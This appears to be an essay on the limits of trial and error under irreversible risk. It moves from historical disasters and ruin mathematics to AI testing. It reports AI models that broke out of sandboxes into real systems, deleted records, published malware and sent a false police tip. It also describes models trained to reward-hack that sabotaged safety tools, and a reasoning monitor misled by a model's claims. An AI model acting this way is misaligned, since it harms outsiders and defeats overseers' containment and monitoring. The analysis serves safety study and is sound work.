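### How each condition can fail

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, mainly because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had a bound on the loss, but it depended on their wrong assumption about the lithium.

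The hormone diethylstilbestrol caused harm that was not observable until years later. American doctors began giving it to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriages, and most of the mothers and babies seemed well. In 1971 doctors linked the drug to a rare vaginal cancer that even careful monitoring of the births could not have detected, because it appeared in some of the daughters when they were in their teens or early twenties.

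The time available to respond to a failed experiment depends partly on its design. In a London drug trial in 2006, six healthy men became the first people to receive an antibody called TGN1412. The staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, but the reaction took longer to appear, so they had dosed other men before they could see how the first responded. All six suffered organ failure but survived. If the staff had waited a day after dosing the first man, one man would have needed intensive care instead of six.

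Cane toads did damage in Australia that people can't undo. In 1935 scientists brought roughly a hundred toads to Queensland and bred them, hoping they would eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across much of northern Australia and poisoned native predators that ate them. At the start, someone could have killed every toad in an afternoon. People can often live with a small permanent change, but this one grew because the toads reproduced.

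The last condition failed on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but those flights were good evidence only for Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, a number grew too large for the space the software allowed it, and the rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after lift-off.

Some conditions matter more than others. A tight, reliable bound on losses makes up for weaknesses elsewhere. If the worst possible loss is an hour's production, it hardly matters that nobody can recover the hour. The other conditions can't make up for a missing bound, because noticing a disaster is little use to people who can't stop it. A probe that fails only the last condition may do no harm itself, but it can make people confident enough to do something harmful later.

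An experiment that does little direct harm can also be dangerous because of what people learn from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect people, but scientists suspect that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The researchers soon published their work, and nobody can withdraw that knowledge now.

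### Many small risks

A strategy of probing involves many trials, and a risk that looks negligible in one of them may not be negligible in all of them together. Suppose each trial has a chance *p* of ruin, meaning a loss that ends the series, and that the trials are independent. The chance of surviving one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of surviving *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one ruin is:

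1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of ruin per trial | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each trial has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin over a thousand trials is 63%. To keep that total at 1%, people would have to reduce the risk of each trial to about 1 in 100,000.

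The formula assumes that the chance never changes, but people who learn from their trials should be able to reduce it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a more general version. It multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, given that none has happened so far. The product is the overall chance of survival, whether or not the rounds are independent.

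If people learn from each trial how to make the next one safer, the total risk of ruin depends on how fast they learn. If the first trial has a 1% chance of ruin and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total never reaches 2%, however many trials they run. If the chance instead falls slowly, from 1 in 101 to 1 in 102, then 1 in 103, and so on, the chance of surviving *n* trials is 100/(100 + *n*), which is 50% after 100 trials and 10% after 900. Ruin is then almost certain if the trials continue long enough, even though each is safer than the last.

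Failures with a shared cause can be harder to survive than independent ones, even when they are less likely. Suppose a thousand towns try the same new water treatment, and in each town it has a 0.1% chance of poisoning the supply. If the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one town's supply is poisoned, but the chance that more than five are is below 0.1%, and neighbouring towns can send clean water. If the danger instead comes from a fault that is either in every batch of the chemical or in none, the chance that any town is affected is only 0.1%, but all thousand would lose their water together and no neighbour could help. This second situation is worse if the region can survive the loss of a few towns' water but not the loss of everyone's, even though it looks much better by the ruin formula.

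Backup systems are less reliable when a shared cause can make them fail. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will all fail once in a million times if they are independent, but as often as once in a hundred if a single fault disables all three. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, review work suggesting that such failures are becoming a larger part of global risk, because human activity has grown in scale and become more connected and less diverse. They also describe tipping points, where a small change sets off a large, abrupt one that is hard to reverse. Near a tipping point, a probe could violate the conditions on loss, time and repair at the same time.

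### What a clean record shows

People rarely know *p*. They usually have a record of trials in which nothing went wrong, and they want to know how much it should reassure them.

If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. The approximation is poor for very short records. After ten trials without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

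The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

A thousand clean trials can't exclude a failure rate as high as 0.3%, and at that rate the ruin formula gives a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next thousand. That may not matter much if a failure means a spoiled batch. If it means ruin, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, and a failure in any of them would be ruinous.

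The rule also assumes that the trials are representative, and often they aren't. Interviews with a thousand elderly mushroom pickers would reveal no fatal poisonings among them, because anyone who had died could not be interviewed. The flights of Ariane 4 were unrepresentative of Ariane 5 because the trajectory changed. Shared causes also weaken the evidence. If a thousand trials come in ten batches, and everything in a batch succeeds or fails together, they count as only ten trials, so the bound is 26% and not 0.3%.

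### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Most of the mathematical theory of learning by trial and error assumes that a learner can recover from any failure. Either it can always get back to where it was, or someone resets it after each attempt, as in a video game. The learner can then try everything and see what works. Several researchers have asked what happens without that assumption.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that choose actions, observe the results and collect rewards in a world that never restarts. They considered agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any world whose probabilities a computer program could describe, the agent will eventually do as well as anyone could from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet this standard, because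 it only has to do as well as is possible from inside the trap.

They also assumed that the real world has no "heaven", a course of action that brings almost the maximum reward forever. They proved that under these conditions, any event the agent could bring about will either happen or become permanently out of reach, with probability 1. One such event is the agent's own destruction. If that becomes permanently out of reach, they call the agent incapacitated, since an advanced agent that can't find any way to destroy itself must have lost most of its ability to act. (They point out that mental hospitals know that even a pen gives a patient this ability.)

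The proof depends on the agent never being able to rule anything out. Suppose it has tried some action a hundred times and got nothing. There is a possible world, identical to this one so far, in which the hundred-and-first attempt leads to heaven. An agent that has to do well in every possible world can't ignore that one, so it has to keep trying everything. If one of the things it tries has at least a chance ε of destroying it each time, the ruin formula applies again: its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero because *n* has no limit.

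One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Most people would say he made the right choice, and the theorem is mainly an argument against demanding the guarantee. It gives no timescale for destruction, and it doesn't apply to an agent that is willing to stop exploring.

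Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that does stop probing. One option always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never switches. At the start, trying the second option once is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will never switch has risen to 102 in 103. Another attempt is then expected to lose more reward than it gains, so the agent has a reason to stop. But if the option switches at step 200, the agent may never find out.

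Their own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which leaves the exploring to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of handing over falls to zero. In a small simulated world where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over on about 7% of steps and did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Its exploration is safe as long as the mentor is, but it can still walk into a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

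Plaut, Zhu and Russell also use a mentor, but their learner tries only to avoid catastrophe. In each round, it sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. It never finds out how risky its action was. This is realistic, since people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The learner should end up almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

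To learn from the mentor's answers, the learner has to apply them to other situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The extra risk from using it is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. Their first result shows that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, a learner whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions where the right action in one reveals nothing about the right action in the next. The learner can't ask about most of the regions, so it has to guess, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

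Their second result is positive, but it also assumes that the mentor decides by a rule from a known family simple enough for a learner to pick up in the ordinary setting, where mistakes do little harm. The learner mostly follows a standard algorithm and asks for help whenever the situation is unlike any it has asked about before. As the number of rounds grows, both its rate of asking and its total extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero.

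This can happen slowly, however. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the guaranteed limit on questions over *T* rounds grows like *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), and the limit on extra risk shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits over a million rounds are about 100,000 questions and 1% extra risk when *n* = 1, and about 720,000 questions and 52% extra risk when *n* = 10. These are upper limits, and a real learner might do much better, but the guarantee is already very weak with ten numbers.

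*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to learners that have to earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, in a world without resets. The paper uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why these learners need help. A learner faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it has no information about which is which, it can only guess, however intelligent it is.

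A learner without a mentor might still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that chooses in each round whether to act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero and reveals nothing. Acting gives a reward of at most 1 but could cause a loss of any size, and similar situations have similar rewards. If very strange situations are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to start learning and can do no better than abstain forever. Between these extremes, it can learn by acting only in fairly familiar situations and stopping where the evidence shows that acting does harm.

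These theorems are about idealised learners, and some of their assumptions may not hold in situations that Cynefin calls complex. A mentor who already knows which actions are safe is an expert, so a problem with such a mentor is at least partly what Cynefin calls complicated. In a complex situation, there may be nobody to ask. The assumption that similar situations call for similar actions is also doubtful there, because minor changes in a complex system can have major consequences. Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with a safe way of doing nothing, and there is an older argument about whether that exists.

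### Whether it is safe not to try

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He says that trial and error can't work for such risks, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. People would have to foresee the first such disaster and make sacrifices to prevent it. He doubts that they are naturally good at this, because their habits for dealing with danger come from earthquakes, epidemics and wars, which have happened many times and which humanity has always survived.

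Bostrom gives the first atomic test, in 1945, as the earliest man-made example. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. Physicists could work out before the test that the danger was remote. Nine years later, the designers of Castle Bravo also relied on calculation, but the bomb's yield was two and a half times what they had predicted.

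In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that refusing to take risks is often the more dangerous choice. He had already defended this view in *Trial Without Error*, a 1979 letter to *American Scientist*, where he denied that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had refuted his claim that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing dangers before they appear, with resilience, which means coping with them afterwards and learning from them.

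*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a largely critical review, sets out the three principles behind Wildavsky's book. The first is that nobody can ever be certain about safety. The second is that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm, so banning a thing for its dangers also removes whatever protection it gave. The third is that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks, because parts that never meet danger can't adapt when conditions change. Wildavsky concluded that people should judge a policy by its net benefit, not by whether it does any harm.

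In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky accepts that anticipation is sometimes better, but only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and act on that knowledge. These conditions nearly describe Cynefin's ordered domains. They concern knowledge, while Bostrom's concern how large and permanent the loss would be. So the two men would agree that people should prevent a catastrophe they understand and can use trial and error on a nuisance they don't. They disagree about a catastrophe that people don't understand.

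Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. The conflict with Bostrom is therefore partly about how often people are in that position, and Wildavsky thought they were far too quick to imagine themselves in it.

His strongest evidence was that society had become safer while it kept introducing new hazards. He inferred that the safety benefits of new things outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far, because many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and some of the improvement came from governments that monitored public health in anticipation of trouble. Extending the argument to existential risks raises another problem, because the record consists entirely of errors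 that humanity survived and so, like the mushroom pickers, isn't a representative sample.

Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across a whole society and says little about who gets which. People harmed by somebody else's trial may not care that the average improved. Wildavsky also claims that backups and competing firms make a system safer by dividing the risk, and Short regards independence as a critical condition for that claim. The same condition applies to the claim that the parts should take risks so that the whole can stay stable. This approach works as long as a part can fail without bringing down the rest, as one restaurant can but one large bank perhaps can't.

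Despite these objections, Wildavsky's main point holds, because doing nothing can be dangerous even when the stakes are very high. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, discuss the paradox that precaution may hold back risky research that is the only way to a solution. They suggest that too little precaution may have caused many deaths at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that too much may have caused deaths later, when people questioned the safety of the AstraZeneca vaccine.

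In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development would be irreversible and better information might arrive later. They showed that even someone who is not averse to risk and chooses by expected benefit alone should count the loss of future options against developing now.

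Suppose a dam would bring a benefit of 6 a year, and the untouched valley is worth either 1 or 9 a year, with equal chances. The valley's average value is 5, which is less than the dam's benefit. People are planning for two years and will learn the valley's true value after the first. If they build at once, they get 6 + 6 = 12. If they wait, they get 5 on average in the first year. In the second, they build if the valley is worth 1 and keep it if it is worth 9, which averages (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5. The total is 12.5, so it is better to wait.

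Changing either assumption changes the answer. If people could restore the valley for free, they should build at once and review the decision after a year, which yields 13.5 on average. If they learned nothing by waiting, leaving the valley alone for both years would yield only 10, so they should also build.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on where information comes from. In Arrow and Fisher's argument, it can arrive while people wait. Wildavsky thought that people usually have to try something to get it, in which case they lose something by waiting and learn nothing. Bostrom argues that some trials leave nobody to use the information. Arrow and Fisher treat losing an option as a finite loss, which a large enough benefit can outweigh, and the people in their example survive into the second year, when they can regret building the dam.

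All three arguments can bear on one decision. To use invented numbers, suppose humanity faces a 0.2% chance of ruin every year from existing dangers. A new technology would halve that yearly risk, but introducing it carries a one-time 1% chance of ruin.

| Period | Chance of ruin without the technology | Chance of ruin with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 years | 3.9% | 3.0% |

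Refusing the trial is safer over five years. Over twenty, it is riskier, as Wildavsky would expect, even though the table includes only the risk of ruin. But if a year of study could cut the risk of introducing the technology from 1% to 0.5%, it would be worth waiting, because the delay adds only about 0.1% of risk from existing dangers. If another year would cut it only from 0.5% to 0.45%, it would be better to go ahead.

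People have to calculate the 1% figure, as the physicists did in 1945, or estimate it from smaller trials that they can survive, because they can't introduce the technology repeatedly and count the disasters. Smaller trials help only if they resemble the real one closely enough. Even then, by the rule of three, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

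## How AI systems are tested and released, and where containment failed

AI developers already work partly by trial. They deliberately build faulty models to study, and they test new models before release, give them to a few users first, then release them widely and watch what happens. Each of these practices is a probe in Cynefin's sense, because developers use it to learn things they can't work out by analysis. In 2026, some of these probes went wrong. Models belonging to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, got into computers that had nothing to do with their tasks, and the companies took weeks or months to notice.

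### Models with a deliberate flaw

Researchers sometimes train a fault into a model to study it, much as medical researchers breed mice that develop a disease. They often use a small model, which is cheap to train and can't do much harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company used a larger model, from its Opus line.

The fault was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task it was set. This can happen in reinforcement learning because the developer strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which cheating was possible.

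The researchers then gave the flawed model simulated jobs. Another language model simulated every tool, so the flawed model had no real computers to attack. The flawed model tried to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before the bad training misbehaved less, as did several public Claude models. Anthropic concluded that a lot of cheating in training can lead a model to take a long series of harmful actions to finish a task. It also found evidence that training aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce the cheating.

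This fitted the result of an earlier study, from November 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that an experimental Anthropic model in that study began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to.

The loss is limited as long as the tools are fake and nobody uses the flawed model for real work. But testing with fake tools also restricts what researchers can learn, since a model might act differently when the consequences are real.

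Developers can also undo a fault in a model they mean to release if they see it early enough, whereas people usually cannot undo a change to a complex system so completely. In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview when the model started addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding too many caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, lost three days of training, and changed the training environments before resuming.

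### Tests before release

Developers and outside partners evaluate a model before its release. In a common cybersecurity exercise, the model has to find secret information on a target computer. Testers record its actions and written reasoning. Depending on the results, the developer can retrain the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

To measure what a model can do, testers often switch off the safeguards it will have after release. The model being tested is therefore more dangerous than the one the public will use, and how much harm it could do depends heavily on the sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from everything else.

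This worked reasonably well with Claude Mythos 5.1. An outside partner saw the model read files beyond its sandbox, so Anthropic learned about a weakness, and the damage was small. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it.

Tests can also cover the wrong situations. Anthropic didn't report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a financial crime. It explained that it didn't trust the results because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). The next summer, the same model caused trouble in a much more ordinary way, by filling in a form on a website.

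### Release to a few users

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but did not offer the model to the public. The blogger thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have let anyone with a credit card find unknown security flaws in nearly all important software. A limited release lets the developer see what a powerful model does when people use it for real work, while the choice of users limits who can misuse it.

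The developer depends on those users for much of what it observes. By the summer, selected partners had Claude Mythos 5, which runs without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing rules of practice for these partners, although it had already asked outside evaluators to commit to a set of rules.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can end a partner's access in minutes, but the partner will still know about any security flaws it found with the model. That knowledge is harmless, and even useful, if the partner reports the flaws to whoever can repair them, so the choice of partners matters at least as much as their number.

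### General release with monitoring

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos Preview card. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards, including classifiers. These are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block prohibited requests such as writing malicious software.

General release reveals more than any other practice because millions of people try things that no tester would think of. It can also lead to quick corrections. Fable 5 came with a hidden limit on its use for AI research, and researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the company had withdrawn the policy by 10 June, the day after the card's date.

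This shows how quickly a developer can change a policy when the people affected know about it and complain loudly. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a developer would fix faults that nobody can see. Critics here didn't have to discover the company's safeguards on AI development by experiment, because the first version of the system card had described them.

A developer can reverse a release while the model runs only on its own servers, because it can alter or withdraw the model there. Once it has published the weights for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back.

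### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it announced three incidents in which Claude models had got into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

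The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target of the same name, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it realised the accounts were real.

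On 9 September, Anthropic described a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after being unable to abandon its task. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The three incidents announced in July involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 transcripts in the first search. If such failures had been spread evenly, a set of 1,000 tests would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. But four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, and one partner had built the exercises behind all four incidents, so a single inspection of that partner's network settings might have prevented them all.

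The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. Its testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI's best-known case began early on the morning of 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual public safeguards, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. It emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September.

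The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that there was no evidence that personal information had been accessed, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "unacceptable".

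The false tip came a month after the Medicare breach. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out when it sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The tip was marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police objected to a two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip, though the full gap was nearly twelve weeks.

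Two days later, Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required payment or permission, and got round limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the incidents it had reported earlier.

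| Incident | Happened | Those affected learned of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in outside systems | January | By 9 September | Up to 8 months |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | 10–11 September | 12 weeks |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October | Nearly 12 weeks |

The police and Services Australia both learned what had happened from the company whose model had done it. The developers had the records all along but hadn't read the relevant ones. An outcome that is observable in principle can go unnoticed for months because a few harmful runs are hidden among billions of ordinary ones.

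### What the developers changed

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It then built a classifier that monitors for attempts to leave the environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation.

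Its partners now have to check the environment before each evaluation. They should ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved within the rules, because a model that can't succeed that way is more likely to try breaking them. Limits should be phrased as instructions. If someone has left the connection open, "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it finds is real.

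In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Сизов (2026) adds in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, that access will stay off until the company is confident it can control its agents. The false tip came before the August measures, so it doesn't show that they failed. But those measures focused on cybersecurity tests and high-risk training, and Haiku's task involved neither an attack nor any obvious danger.

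On 28 September, OpenAI apologised to Australia in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and confirmed that the unauthorised access had happened during internal training and evaluation. It also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat. The Australian government ordered a review and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

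Blocking actions as they happen is probably the most valuable of these changes, because the other delays hardly matter if the harmful action never takes place. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught these behaviours. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. The mistake that helped to cause the incident would therefore also have defeated this safeguard.

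### What the falling test figures show

Newer Claude models do better in a test modelled on the worst of the incidents. Anthropic built a simulation of the situation Mythos 5 had faced, with no solution within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Part of that drop may reflect a bad starting point, because Mythos 5 also did unusually poorly in other tests of the same behaviour. But there is some evidence that the newer models have really improved, possibly because Anthropic added more training aimed at good behaviour. That training made models less inclined to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

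A rate of 30% is still high for something developers do thousands of times. If every run carried that risk independently, two runs would have about an even chance of producing at least one harmful action. Most exercises have a permitted solution, so the rate in ordinary testing should be lower, but this test can't show how much lower.

In the simulated copy, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment wasn't real. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would have done on the real internet. Mythos 5 is more worrying in this respect. When the researchers reran parts of its original transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

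Testers can also only test situations they have thought of. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has now added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

### How the four practices compare

The conditions from the previous section give a rough way to compare the practices. The judgements in the table are based on the 2026 record and apply to models that run on the developer's own servers.

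| Practice | Is the loss bounded? | Is the outcome observable? | Is there time to respond? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately flawed models | Yes, while every tool is simulated | Yes, though behaviour may differ outside | Yes | Yes, by deleting the model |
| Tests before release | Only if the isolation holds | Yes, if someone reads the records | Little until July; more with live blocking | The model, yes; harm to outsiders, often not |
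| Limited release | Partly, by the choice of users | Partly, since partners see most of it | Depends on how fast partners report | Access, yes; what users have learned, no |
| General release | Partly, by safeguards, with very many users | Well for obvious faults, badly for rare ones | Quick for faults that users complain about | The model and its rules, yes; harm already done, often not |

In 2026, the risk did not rise steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, even though more of the world comes into contact with the model at each stage. The most serious Claude incidents happened in tests before release, where the developer had removed the safeguards and relied on the sandbox to contain the model. Fable 5, the public model, was better protected in this respect than the tests were. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents the company had announced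 in July.

Developers still have reason to test models without safeguards. If they left the safeguards on, they would learn what the safeguards stop but not what the model can do, and someone who later got around the safeguards would find that out before they did. But a test without safeguards needs more protection around it than a public release does. Until August 2026, Anthropic relied on a setting on a third party's network to protect some of its tests.

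### Cheap failures or a misplaced boundary

A supporter of probing could be fairly pleased with this record. Nobody died, the false tip ended up as spam, and the Medicare portal held no sensitive personal data. Developers also learned that their isolation was weak, their monitoring was too slow, and a model could reason its way into continuing. They worked on all three problems within months, and newer models behave better in the tests.

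Developers are also getting better at helping others learn from incidents. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for outside researchers to study, and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. In a separate set of case studies, Anthropic argues that concrete examples, such as an agent that alters records or hides a change to code, let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. On this view, it was lucky that the faults appeared in 2026, in models that did limited damage. In New Brunswick, by contrast, decades of successful control had left forest managers at risk of a larger disaster.

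Critics can reply that these weren't safe-to-fail experiments, because nobody had decided beforehand that the possible loss was acceptable. The developers thought their models were isolated, or were only looking things up, and they were wrong about what the models could affect. The designers of Castle Bravo made the same kind of mistake when they calculated a limit from a false assumption. The people harmed also hadn't agreed to take part. One company lost records and had its users' data copied, and Philadelphia detectives received a false lead in a murder case.

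In the Claude incidents, the damage was limited mainly by what the models were trying to do, not by a boundary that anyone had designed. Anthropic found that they pursued only the exercise, never tried to hide what they had done, and always acted alone. That evidence doesn't extend to other companies' systems, since Сизов reports that OpenAI's agents worked together to break into websites. Even in the most reassuring case, the internal model's decision to stop its attack may have been luck, because it usually carried on when researchers reran it.

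Anthropic's first explanation was also wrong. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. A developer acting only on that explanation would have repaired the network without changing the model. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless, and that it should not have taken their word for what they believed. It still hasn't found a single root cause.

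Both sides are partly right. The failures did little harm and the corrections were real, but developers hadn't designed the tests to limit the harm and learned only afterward that it was small, so the next failure may do more. They could design for this by planning each test as if containment had already failed and asking how much a model could do before someone stopped it. In the Claude incidents, each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody intervened.

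## Whether safe trials can prepare for the first dangerous one

In 2026, developers could learn from their models' escapes because nobody had suffered irreparable harm. Someone who distrusts trial and error can accept this and still doubt that the lessons will hold for a system capable of causing such harm, because developers would have to get that system right before they had seen one like it fail.

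### The argument from the first critical try

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but he thinks a misaligned system above a dangerous level of ability could kill everyone. The "first critical try" is the first time an AI system could cause an irrecoverable disaster if its alignment had failed. He thinks most of the danger comes from having to get that try right.

Yudkowsky doesn't think developers would stay below the dangerous level for long. The necessary computer chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so he expects that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He thinks a system weak enough to be safe couldn't stop them, so somebody will make the critical try and researchers have limited time to prepare.

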